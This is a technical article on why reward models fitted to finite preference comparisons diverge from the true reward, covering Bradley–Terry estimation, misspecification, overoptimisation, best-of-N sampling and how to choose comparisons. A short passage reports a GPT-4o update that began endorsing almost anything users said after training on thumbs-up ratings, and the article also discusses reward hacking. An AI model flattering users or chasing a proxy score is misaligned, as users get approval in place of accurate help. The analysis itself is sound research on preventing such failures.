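# Train-test gaps in reward models fitted to finite preference data

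## Reward models, the oracle and three meanings of agreement

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how good the response is. Language model developers fit reward models to comparisons, in which an annotator, who may be a person or another AI system, sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, or have it write several and keep the one with the highest score. The training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses comparisons because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write an ideal answer themselves.

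*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a running example in which the prompt asks who is president of South Africa. One system answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's label form a preference pair. To build a reward model, developers often take a pretrained language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, and train the result on such pairs.

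The policy is the language model that writes the responses. It assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response y given a prompt x. The reference policy is the policy before optimisation, usually a model already tuned on human-written demonstrations. In the standard pipeline, it also writes the responses that annotators compare. The theory assumes that the annotators' labels reflect a true reward function, the oracle, which the reward model should recover. When the preferences come from people, nobody observes the oracle directly. A reward model can agree with the oracle in several senses, and a developer who has established one may wrongly assume that the others hold too.

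### From comparisons to a loss

To get from labels to scores, one needs an assumption about how annotators choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(x, y) is the oracle's reward, then

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting a reward model r to n pairs then means minimising the log loss on the sample:

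−(1/n) Σ ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

The loss on a pair is 0.69 if the model scores both responses equally, 0.05 if it scores the winner 3 points higher and 3.05 if it scores the winner 3 points lower, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Liu and colleagues point out that when the score is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes, fitting the reward model reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. This still leaves many weights to estimate, since the survey gives 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a small model by current standards.

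The population loss is the expected loss on a new pair from the same process as the training pairs. Training minimises the sample loss, but the developer wants a low population loss. The train-test gap is the difference between performance on the fitted pairs and on unseen ones.

Both formulas depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no predicted preference, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The amount added can differ between prompts. The comparisons therefore determine how much better one response is than another to the same prompt, but not whether a response scoring 2.3 on a cooking question is better than one scoring 1.9 on a legal question. This does no harm when choosing among responses to a single prompt, but a rule such as "accept anything above 2" depends on absolute scores, which the comparisons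 don't determine.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy π and the reference policy π₀, it is the average of ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over responses y from π, and then over prompts x. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ rarely produces. For example, if a policy always gives a response to which the reference policy assigns probability 1/8, its divergence is ln 8, or about 2.08. The divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the policies generally changes its value. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of it from the reward during training, or cap it, to keep the policy near the kind of response that annotators compared.

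Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the population loss equals a constant that no reward model can reduce, plus the average KL divergence between the true preference probability for a pair and the probability that the reward model implies. The average weights each pair by how often it is sampled for comparison, so pairs that annotators seldom or never see contribute little or nothing to it.

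### Unbiasedness, population loss and consistency

An estimate is unbiased if its average over all the datasets that could have been collected equals the true value. Bradley–Terry scores are generally biased. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (Wang, Shah and Ravi, 2019) studies a fixed set of competitors in which every pair meets the same number of times. The fraction of meetings that one competitor wins is an unbiased estimate of its chance of winning. The fitted score is a nonlinear function of that fraction, so upward and downward errors do not cancel, and an unconstrained fit tends to overstate the lead of strong competitors. Because a competitor can win every meeting and so receive an infinite score, the bias of the unconstrained fit is undefined and its mean squared error is infinite.

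Capping the scores prevents infinite estimates but reverses the bias. Wang and colleagues simulated 25 competitors with true scores spread evenly from −1 to 1, with each pair meeting five times. The capped fit scored the best competitors too low and the worst too high. Setting the cap somewhat beyond the true range removed much of this bias, and the squared error still fell at the best possible rate.

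Low population loss means that the one reward model the developer has achieves a low average loss over inputs, whereas unbiasedness concerns an average over datasets. It is the easiest of the three to check, because the developer can estimate it directly from held-out pairs.

Consistency means that the estimate approaches the oracle as the data grow. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, restate the classical theorem for a fixed set of responses that annotators compare with fixed frequencies. As the number of pairs grows, the probability that any fitted score differs from the oracle's by more than a given margin goes to zero, however small the margin. They then prove that for every sample size above 500 there is a problem with only three responses on which, with probability at least 0.09, the fit's population loss exceeds the oracle's by an arbitrarily large amount.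 Both results can hold because the first concerns a fixed problem as the data grow, while the second allows a different problem for each sample size. The second result is a worst case built around a very rare comparison, but a developer with one dataset is closer to that case than to having unlimited data.

None of this guarantees much about a single response, as one pair can show. If the true reward of response A is 1 higher than that of response B, annotators prefer A 73.1% of the time. When four annotators label the pair and it is fitted separately from all the others, the fitted reward difference is the logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses.

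| Labels for A, out of 4 | Share of possible datasets | Fitted difference (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.6% | +∞ |
| 3 | 42.0% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0 |
| 1 | 5.7% | −1.10 |
| 0 | 0.5% | −∞ |

The win fraction is unbiased, since its average over the rows is 73.1%, but no row contains the right difference, and B comes out ahead in about one dataset in sixteen. Suppose the developer has drawn the dataset in which A won once, this pair makes up one in a thousand of the comparisons in the population, and the reward model matches the oracle exactly on the rest. The mistake then raises the population loss by about 0.0005, from a floor of roughly 0.58 if the other pairs are about as evenly matched. An ordinary held-out test would not detect so small an increase, yet a system choosing between A and B by score would return B every time. Consistency guarantees only that further labels on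 this pair would eventually correct the order. Even with a hundred labels, the standard error of the fitted difference would be about 0.23.

Real reward models score all responses through shared features rather than fitting each pair separately, so the estimate for a pair with one label also depends on the labels of similar pairs. This reduces the noise considerably, but it also lets an odd label shift the scores of responses that no annotator compared.

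### What separates the fitted model from the oracle

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse what happens to a reward model as the policy moves away from the responses it was trained on, and their analysis suggests a way to divide up its error. Write L₀ for the population loss on pairs from the reference policy and L₁ for the loss on pairs from the optimised policy. Let r̂ be the fitted model, R the oracle, and r° the model that unlimited data from the reference policy would pick out of the available class. The excess loss on the responses that the optimised policy produces is then

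L₁(r̂) − L₁(R) = (L₀(r̂) − L₀(r°)) + (L₀(r°) − L₀(R)) + shift,

where the shift is the amount by which the fitted model's excess loss on the new responses exceeds its excess loss on the old ones.

The difference between r̂ and r° is estimation error. It comes from having a finite sample, and it goes to zero as pairs accumulate.

The difference between r° and R is misspecification, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Ackermann and colleagues treat it as normal for the human reward function to lie outside the class of functions the reward model can represent. The Bradley–Terry assumption can also fail. For example, if annotators as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their choices. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the assumption fails, the fit with unlimited data converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities,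 measured by average KL divergence over the pairs compared.

r° is the closest model in the class only over the pairs compared, and a different set of pairs would usually have a different closest model. Once the policy has moved, r° is generally no longer the best available approximation on the policy's responses, and Ackermann and colleagues show that the resulting loss need not vanish even with unlimited preference data. This argument depends on misspecification, meaning that the class does not contain the oracle. If the class did contain it, unlimited data would eventually cover every response, because a language model gives each one some positive probability, and the shift would become harmless. With a real dataset, the shift matters in either case because it moves the policy toward responses for which there are few pairs and the estimation error is large.

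*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a different derivation to reach a related division, with separate terms for sampling error, reward shift and how developers estimate the KL penalty. More pairs improve the fit on the training distribution, and pairs closer to the optimised policy's output reduce the shift. The theory gives no rule for dividing a labelling budget between these two aims.

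### Overfitting and overoptimisation

A reward model can overfit during training. The loss on the training pairs keeps falling while the loss on unseen pairs starts to rise, because the model has learned patterns in the sample that do not hold elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues cite the finding from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, that test loss can worsen after a single pass through the data.

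Overoptimisation occurs after the reward model has been trained, when the policy is optimised against its score. The score keeps rising, but the true reward peaks and then falls. Experimenters can observe this by using a large fixed "gold" reward model as the oracle. Liu and colleagues argue that average error on the comparisons matters less to the outcome than the true reward lost by choosing the highest-scoring response. Searching for high scores favours responses that the model overrates, which is a form of the optimiser's curse.

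In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert makes much the same distinction. An overfitted model does worse on held-out data for the same task. An overoptimised policy has improved at getting a high score, even on validation data, but the score no longer reflects what users want. Lambert concludes that overoptimisation is a measurement problem, not a generalisation problem. This conclusion is reasonable for the policy but too hasty for the reward model. A reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses but wrong on the optimised policy's has failed to generalise to new inputs, and part of that failure can come from its finite training sample.

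Lambert's example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later, after the model had begun to endorse almost anything users told it. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other reward signals in training. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and users in A/B tests preferred it. More ratings of the same kind would probably not have helped, so the problem seems to have been a misspecified reward more than a small sample.

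Validation loss may give little warning of overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), reward models of 44 million parameters ended training with slightly different validation losses. The one with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. This suggests that a slightly lower validation loss is a poor reason to think one reward model safer to optimise than another. It does not show that validation loss is useless, because the models and the differences in loss were small.

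The term "over-optimization" covers different failures, so readers should check which one an author means. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) use it for a reward model that loses accuracy on unseen inputs during its own training, which is closer to overfitting. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) applies it to reward models tuned too closely to a narrow metric, such as accuracy on one static benchmark, and treats it as a synonym for reward hacking.

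### Best-of-N and its distance from the reference policy

Studies of overoptimisation usually plot reward against KL divergence from the reference policy, which they use to measure the amount of optimisation. Best-of-N, a popular optimiser, draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward model score, with no further training. There is a convenient formula for its KL divergence.

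To derive the formula, rank all possible responses by score, and let u be the share of the reference policy's output that scores no higher than a given response. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws it has density N·u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives a divergence of

ln N − (N−1)/N.

This is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.91 for N = 1,000, so even a very large number of samples moves the output only a modest distance.

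Many papers state the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also lists it as a bound. The derivation assumes in effect that the same response never turns up twice. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. Beirami and colleagues show that when no response has probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ. For N = 16 and responses no likelier than one in a million, that is about 0.0005. The formula is therefore safe to use for paragraphs of free text. For yes-or-no questions or short numerical answers, it can greatly overstate the divergence, and Beirami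 and colleagues propose a different estimator, based on the probability that the reference policy assigns to the selected response.

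## How a finite sample of comparisons pulls the fit away from the oracle

Estimation error goes to zero with unlimited data, but it can be infinite with the finite data a developer has. Zhu and colleagues built a small example in which this happens even with a thousand comparisons and every label drawn from the oracle's probabilities.

### One comparison among a thousand

A prompt has three responses with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, and responses 1 and 3 once. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so response 1 has a 73.1% chance of winning any of these comparisons. The reward model is a table with one free score per response.

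Response 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons with response 2, give or take 14, and the fitted difference between their scores is 1, with a standard error of about 0.07. These labels carry no information about response 3, whose score depends only on the single remaining label.

That label gives response 1 an observed win rate of 1 with probability 0.731 and of 0 with probability 0.269. Averaged over all possible datasets, the observed rate is 0.731, which is the oracle's probability, so the observed rate is unbiased. But a single label always makes the fitted difference d infinite. If response 1 won, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so d goes to +∞, and if it lost, d goes to −∞.

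In that second case, which has probability 0.27, response 3 looks like the best of the three, so a policy that maximises the score always returns it and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1. A developer choosing only between responses 1 and 2 would almost surely have picked response 1. Adding a third response and one label for it lowers the expected true reward of the chosen response from 1 to 0.73. With ten such responses, each compared once with response 1, the chance that at least one beats it is 1 − 0.731¹⁰, or about 96%.

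The fit is also badly wrong when the single label matches the majority preference. A large positive d makes response 1 nearly certain to win under the fitted model, but 27% of future annotators will choose response 3, and each such choice adds a loss of about d. The expected loss on a new comparison of the two is therefore about 0.27d, compared with 0.58 for the oracle. When the label goes against the majority, the expected loss is about 0.73|d|. Accuracy would reveal the wrong order but not the overconfidence, because it counts only whether the preferred response scored higher.

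More labels on the neglected pair cure both faults, though at different speeds:

| Labels comparing responses 1 and 3 | Chance that the fitted difference is infinite | Chance that response 3 scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 27% |
| 3 | 41% | 18% |
| 5 | 21% | 12% |
| 11 | 3% | 5% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 0.7% |

Real training runs stop after a finite number of steps, so the scores end up large, not infinite. Shared features let the thousand other labels inform the score of response 3, but they don't remove the problem by themselves. If some weighting of the features puts every training winner above its loser, doubling all the weights lowers the training loss further, so the best fit is again infinite. Liu and colleagues give 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B. With that many features, such a weighting exists for any set of up to 4,096 pairs whose feature differences are linearly independent, whatever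 the labels. The fully trained model then reproduces every label, including those where the annotator happened to choose the worse response.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated the effect with 60 comparisons over 10 or 20 responses, most of them rarely compared. The population loss of the ordinary fit rose as training went on, and a policy optimised against the fitted reward model overoptimised as they relaxed the KL constraint. They ran only one random seed, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, gradually replaces the hard labels with the model's own predictions during training.

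### Why consistency does not settle the matter

The consistency theorem that Zhu and colleagues restate says that the fitted scores converge on the oracle's as n grows, which seems to rule out the effects described above. The theorem assumes that the comparison distribution μ, the probability that each pair comes up for comparison, is fixed. It also requires the comparisons to link all the responses, directly or through intermediates, because otherwise the scores of separate groups can't be placed on a common scale. Under those conditions, the number of labels for every directly linked pair grows without limit as n grows, and the table above shows how the fit changes as labels accumulate.

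Their other theorem lets μ depend on n and shows that the population loss can exceed the oracle's by any chosen amount with probability at least 0.09. For a sample of size n, they compare responses 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and responses 1 and 2 otherwise. The expected number of comparisons involving response 3 is then one for every n. The chance of getting exactly one is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is close to 0.37 for large n. Multiplying by the 0.27 chance that the label goes the wrong way gives about 0.099, and the stated 0.09 comes from rounding both factors down.

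This count omits most of the ways the fit can fail. For large n, the number of comparisons between responses 1 and 3 follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. In 37% of datasets the pair never appears, so the score of response 3 is arbitrary. In another 51% the pair appears and all its labels agree, so the fitted difference is plus or minus infinity. Only about 12% of datasets determine a finite score for response 3.

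The two theorems are compatible because only the second lets the problem change with n. Suppose the rare comparison has a one in a thousand chance of being drawn. A sample of 1,000 pairs contains about one such comparison, so the fit is unreliable. With 25,000 pairs there are about 25, and the fit almost certainly orders the two responses correctly, as consistency requires. But if the rare comparison in another problem comes up only once in 25,000 draws, a fit to 25,000 pairs is as unreliable there as a fit to 1,000 pairs was in the first problem.

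Which theorem describes a real project depends on how the developer spends the labelling budget. Labelling a fixed pool of responses repeatedly is close to the consistency theorem's setting. Developers more often enlarge a preference dataset by collecting labels for new prompts. Each prompt brings new responses, and each response may have only one label however large the dataset becomes. Zhu and colleagues present their construction as a stand-in for this regime, where the number of comparisons is comparable to the number of quantities to estimate and some directions get much less data than others. How well it applies in practice depends on how much the new responses have in common with the old ones.

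### What a bound on the average error allows

Infinite scores are easy to forbid. If the model may only give rewards between 0 and 1, no reward difference can be off by more than 2, and one can ask how the error falls with the number of pairs. The usual answer is a bound that Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove as a lemma, and that reappears in Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. Suppose the developer picks the reward model r̂ from a list of N candidates by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the log loss, and suppose the oracle R is on the list. Write Δr̂ᵢ and ΔRᵢ for the reward differences that r̂ and R give to the two responses in training pair i. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

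Σ (Δr̂ᵢ − ΔRᵢ)² ≤ 2e · ln(N/δ),

where the sum runs over the n training pairs and e is 2.718. The right-hand side does not grow with n, so the mean squared error falls as 1/n.

The proof first bounds the error in the preference probabilities. A candidate whose probabilities differ a lot from the oracle's will usually fit the labels worse than the oracle does, and its chance of fitting them better shrinks exponentially with the total discrepancy. Bounding the chance that any of the N candidates does so adds a ln N term. The candidate with the highest likelihood must therefore have a total squared error in probability of order ln(N/δ). The proof then converts errors in probability into errors in rewards by dividing by the slope of the logistic function, which is at least 0.197 when reward differences lie between −1 and 1. Both papers use the slightly smaller value 1/(2e), about 0.184.

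Suppose ln(N/δ) = 100, which corresponds to about 10⁴² candidates at δ = 0.05, and n = 10,000 pairs. The squared errors then sum to at most 544, so the root-mean-square error in a reward difference is at most 0.23, which is small on a scale where true differences run from −1 to 1. The bound limits only the sum, however, so errors on individual pairs can be much larger. The largest possible error is 2, when the true and fitted differences are at opposite ends of the range, and it adds 4 to the sum. The bound therefore allows an error this large on about 136 pairs if the fit is exact on the rest.

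Even these figures are too favourable, because the constant in the published bound is wrong. If an error in probability is at least 1/(2e) times the error in reward, the squared errors can differ by a factor of up to (2e)², but both proofs multiply by only 2e. The step that compares likelihoods also loses a factor of 2. The stated inequality can fail with only two candidates, the oracle and a rival. If the oracle scores all responses equally and the rival gives one response in each of 10,000 pairs a lead of 0.054, the squared differences between the two sum to 29.2. This is just above the limit of 28.8 that the formula gives for δ = 0.01, so the fit should select the rival at most 1% of the time. It actually selects the rival whenever the responses that the rival favours win more than 5,067 of the 10,000 comparisons, which happens about 9% of the time.

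With both steps repaired, the constant is 2(2e)², or about 59, in place of 5.4:

| For ln(N/δ) = 100 and n = 10,000 | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the sum of squared errors | 544 | 5,911 |
| Root-mean-square error at most | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Pairs on which the bound allows an error of 2 | 136 | 1,478 |

(For errors this large the underlying bound on probabilities is stricter, and applying it directly reduces 1,478 to about 940.) The rate is unaffected, so the two papers' conclusions about how regret and sample size scale need only larger constants at this step. But the difference matters a good deal to someone judging a particular reward model. A model that gives every response the same score is off by at most 1 on any reward difference, so a guarantee of 0.77 is only slightly better than having no reward model. Lowering the guarantee to 0.1 would take about 590,000 pairs.

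The argument so far covers only the pairs in the training set. For new pairs from the same source, Wu and colleagues replace 2e with 6e, because the sampled pairs may be unrepresentative. After the same repairs, the root-mean-square limit in the example is about 1.1, and a constant score does better than that. The argument does not cover pairs from a different source, such as an optimised policy.

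A list of 10⁴² candidates is small by the standards of language models. A linear reward head with 4,096 weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^65,536 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 45,000. With this value and 10,000 pairs, the published formula gives an upper bound of about 25 on the mean squared error. The error can't exceed 4 anyway, so the bound is true but uninformative. This is not evidence that real fits are so poor, because counting settings is a crude measure of complexity that treats two nearly identical sets of weights as separate candidates.

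For linear rewards there is a better measure. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the same root-mean-square error on the compared pairs by

C · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

leaving out a small regularisation term. Here d is the number of features and C is a constant that they do not specify, so the result gives a rate and no number to plan with. Four times as many pairs halve the error, and twice as many features call for about twice as many pairs.

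γ depends on how large the rewards can be. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, 1/γ = 2 + e^M + e^(−M), which is about 5 for M = 1 and about 150 for M = 5. Because n has to grow with 1/γ², the same guarantee takes roughly 870 times as many pairs at M = 5 as at M = 1. This is because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. A response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 6 wins 99.8%, so the labels hardly distinguish the two cases. When one response is overwhelmingly better, a few comparisons are enough to show which one it is, but it takes far more to estimate the size of the gap.

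A shrinking error on the compared pairs does not guarantee a good choice of response either. In the same 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, for every sample size above one. The error on the compared pairs gives more weight to pairs that annotators saw more often, but the response with the highest fitted score may be one they hardly saw. Zhu and colleagues show that the loss shrinks if one first lowers each response's score according to how uncertain it is, an approach known as pessimism.

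### What unlimited data would recover if Bradley–Terry is false

So far, every label has come from a Bradley–Terry model, and the errors have come from having too few labels. If annotators do not choose according to such a model, some error remains at any sample size. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit converges to the closest Bradley–Terry model on the compared pairs, so the remaining error is the difference between that model and the annotators' actual preferences.

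Pukdee and colleagues decompose the population loss into an entropy term and a KL term. The entropy term reflects disagreement among annotators. If they prefer A to B with probability ω, that pair contributes the entropy of ω, whatever scores the reward model assigns. Training can therefore reduce only the KL term. If some set of scores reproduces every ω, the KL term falls to zero and the fit recovers the preference probabilities on all the compared pairs. Otherwise, the fit is the KL projection of the true preferences onto the Bradley–Terry family.

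A preference cycle shows how much the weighting can matter. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and the developer has unlimited labels. Where the loss is lowest, each response's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Solving for the scores gives the following.

| Preference | True probability | Fit when all pairs are equally common | Fit when A–B makes up 80% of comparisons |
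|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 42% |

When all pairs are compared equally often, the three scores are identical and every predicted probability is off by 20 points. When most comparisons are between A and B, the fit reproduces that pair fairly well but the others worse. A scores highest, although 70% of annotators prefer C to it. If the developer had mostly compared C with A, C would have scored highest. These errors don't come from sampling, so a second dataset of the same kind would give the same scores, and agreement between repeated fits doesn't show that the scores are right.

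Pukdee and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data with 16 items and a known score function. They generated one set of labels from a Bradley–Terry model and another from preferences that violate the model but have the same projection, then fitted a small neural network to between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. With more comparisons, the root-mean-square distance from the projected scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 for the Bradley–Terry labels and from 0.25 to 0.07 for the other labels, so the false assumption did not visibly slow the fit's approach to the shared target. However, the average error in the preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley–Terry labels, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the other labels.

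The experiment supports the theorem's account of what the fit approaches as the data grows, but is less clear about the causes of the remaining error. Multiplying the data by 1,024 should cut a pure sampling error by a factor of about 32, but the distance to the target fell only by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5. With the Bradley–Terry labels, it barely changed over the last fourfold increase in data. Some of the 2.8 points is therefore probably due to the training procedure, which ran for a fixed 200 epochs, and not all of the 6.6 points can be due to misspecification.

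A reward model can also fall short because its class is too small, even when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues bound the error in this case by a sum of estimation error, which shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and misspecification error, which does not shrink and measures how far the best model in the class is from the target. The terms for both errors on the compared pairs grow when those pairs are poorly connected to the pairs on which the developer will use the model.

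Reward models can overfit even when the labelling assumption is true. Zhu and colleagues took prompts and responses from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness and used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the oracle. They drew new labels from it according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the labelling assumption held by construction. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters still began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, and their test loss rose. These models are small by current standards, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that with human labels, bias may add to the effect of noise.

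With human labels, nobody knows the true ω, and one label per pair is too few to estimate it, so a developer cannot compute the distance to the projection. How the data were produced gives a partial clue. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry form holds if, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are generated independently. A dataset with separate "good" and "bad" generators can meet this condition by design, but one in which writers edit each rejected response to produce the preferred one strongly violates it. This violation removes the main reason to expect that more labels would bring the fit to the oracle, although it does not prove that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong for those pairs, since independence is sufficient but not necessary.

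## Choosing comparisons and fitting the model

A developer determines much of a reward model's error before training starts, when choosing which responses annotators will compare. The loss function and stopping point affect only how well the model learns from the information in the labels.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues relate a reward model's accuracy on new pairs to margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the difference between the two responses' true rewards. If the fitted difference is off by less than the margin, the reward model still orders the two responses correctly, so pairs with large margins tolerate more error.

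Connectivity measures how tightly the compared pairs constrain the scores of the responses on which the developer will use the model. Take any two reward models f and g from the available class, and write Δf and Δg for the differences they give to the two responses in a pair. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all choices of f and g, of

(average of (Δf − Δg)² over the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the responses of interest).

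Connectivity near zero means that two reward models can agree almost exactly on the training pairs but disagree on the responses that matter. In the earlier three-response example, with its single label for response 3, connectivity is about 0.0045 if all three responses matter equally. Dividing the same 1,001 labels evenly between the two pairs would raise it to 1.5.

If the class of reward models contains the target, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

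mean squared error of reward differences ≤ C · (complexity + M√(ln(2/δ)/n)) / connectivity.

The error on the left is an average over pairs of the responses of interest, not over the training pairs. The complexity term measures how well the class can fit random noise on n pairs, and for most classes it shrinks like 1/√n. Pukdee and colleagues do not give values for the constants C and M, which depend on how large rewards can be, so a developer cannot use the bound to calculate how many labels to buy. However, doubling connectivity lowers the bound as much as quadrupling the number of pairs.

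The mean squared error therefore gives a lower bound on accuracy. For any threshold k, the model can misorder a pair with a margin of at least k only if its error on that pair exceeds k, and the share of pairs with errors that large is at most the mean squared error divided by k². Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.2 and 80% of pairs have a margin of at least 0.5. At most 16% of pairs can have an error above 0.5, so the model orders at least 64% of all pairs correctly.

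Pukdee and colleagues checked both effects on their 16-item synthetic data. Spacing the true scores evenly, so that no two were very close, raised accuracy, mostly in small samples and on the pairs that had been closest. They also varied the rejected responses from very easy to very hard, and both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, because it describes the worst pair of reward models in the class and that pair may not include the oracle. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when margins were already large.

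To test on real data, they trained four linear reward heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
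| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but does better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety and connect poorly to general instructions. UltraFeedback combines large margins with fairly high connectivity and does best. This fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margins and connectivity from those of other differences, such as label quality. PKU-SafeRLHF is at least as accurate as HH-RLHF, despite having about a quarter of its connectivity and slightly smaller margins. The margins in the table also come from the fitted models, so an overconfident fit inflates them.

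Connectivity is still the more practical of the two quantities. For a linear head, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of feature differences, which depends on the responses and not on the labels. A developer can therefore compute it before paying any annotators, given a sample of the responses on which the model will be used. Better-connected pairs reduce estimation error on those responses, but they do not correct a wrong model of how annotators choose.

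### Building pairs by best-of-N sampling

Some developers try to get more information from each label by sampling N responses to a prompt and pairing the best with either the worst or a random one of the others. Ordinary pairwise comparison is the case N = 2. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a reward model learns from such pairs, assuming the labeler never errs in picking the best response.

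They start with a simplified version in which the rejected response is an independent draw from the same generator. The Bradley–Terry model then holds exactly, and with unlimited data the learned score of a response is

ln(probability that best-of-N returns it / probability that a single draw returns it),

plus a constant for each prompt. When no single response is likely, this is close to (N − 1) ln F plus a constant, where F is the share of the generator's output that scores no higher. The learned scores put responses in the oracle's order, but the gaps between them depend on ranks and on N. Between a response at the median and one at the 90th percentile, the gap is 0.59 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16, whatever the oracle's rewards. A developer who changes N should therefore expect to retune the weight of the KL penalty during policy training.

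In practice the rejected response comes from the same N candidates, so the better response wins every comparison. The loss then keeps falling as the scores spread apart, so there is no finite best fit, even with unlimited data, unless the developer caps the scores. With capped scores, the fit approaches the simplified version as N grows.

Increasing N widens margins and lowers connectivity. A pair consists of two below-median responses only if all N candidates are below the median, which happens for one pair in 4 at N = 2 and one in 65,536 at N = 16. At large N, the model therefore learns how the best responses differ from the rest but gets almost no data on how mediocre responses differ from bad ones.

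Pukdee and colleagues measured the trade-off between N and the number of pairs. They generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used a strong reward model as the oracle, and fitted a linear head. When the rejected response was chosen at random, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. They recommend large N when labels are scarce, and small N when labels are cheap and generation is the main expense.

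Whether a large N saves labels depends on what counts as a label. A knockout tournament among N candidates takes N − 1 pairwise comparisons, because every candidate except the winner has to lose once. Pukdee and colleagues state that it takes about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds.

| For equal accuracy | N = 2 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Responses to generate | 16,384 | 32,768 |
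| Pairwise judgements to find the best responses | 8,192 | 30,720 |

If annotators can only compare two responses at a time, N = 16 requires nearly four times as many judgements and twice as many generated responses as N = 2. It saves effort only when an annotator can pick the best of sixteen at a glance, which is plausible for images but much less so for long answers. A developer who collects fifteen comparisons per prompt could also train on all fifteen.

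On synthetic data, where the test weighted every response equally, small N eventually did better than large N. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by as much as 10 points. This reversal did not appear on UltraFeedback, perhaps because its test pairs don't cover the whole range of quality.

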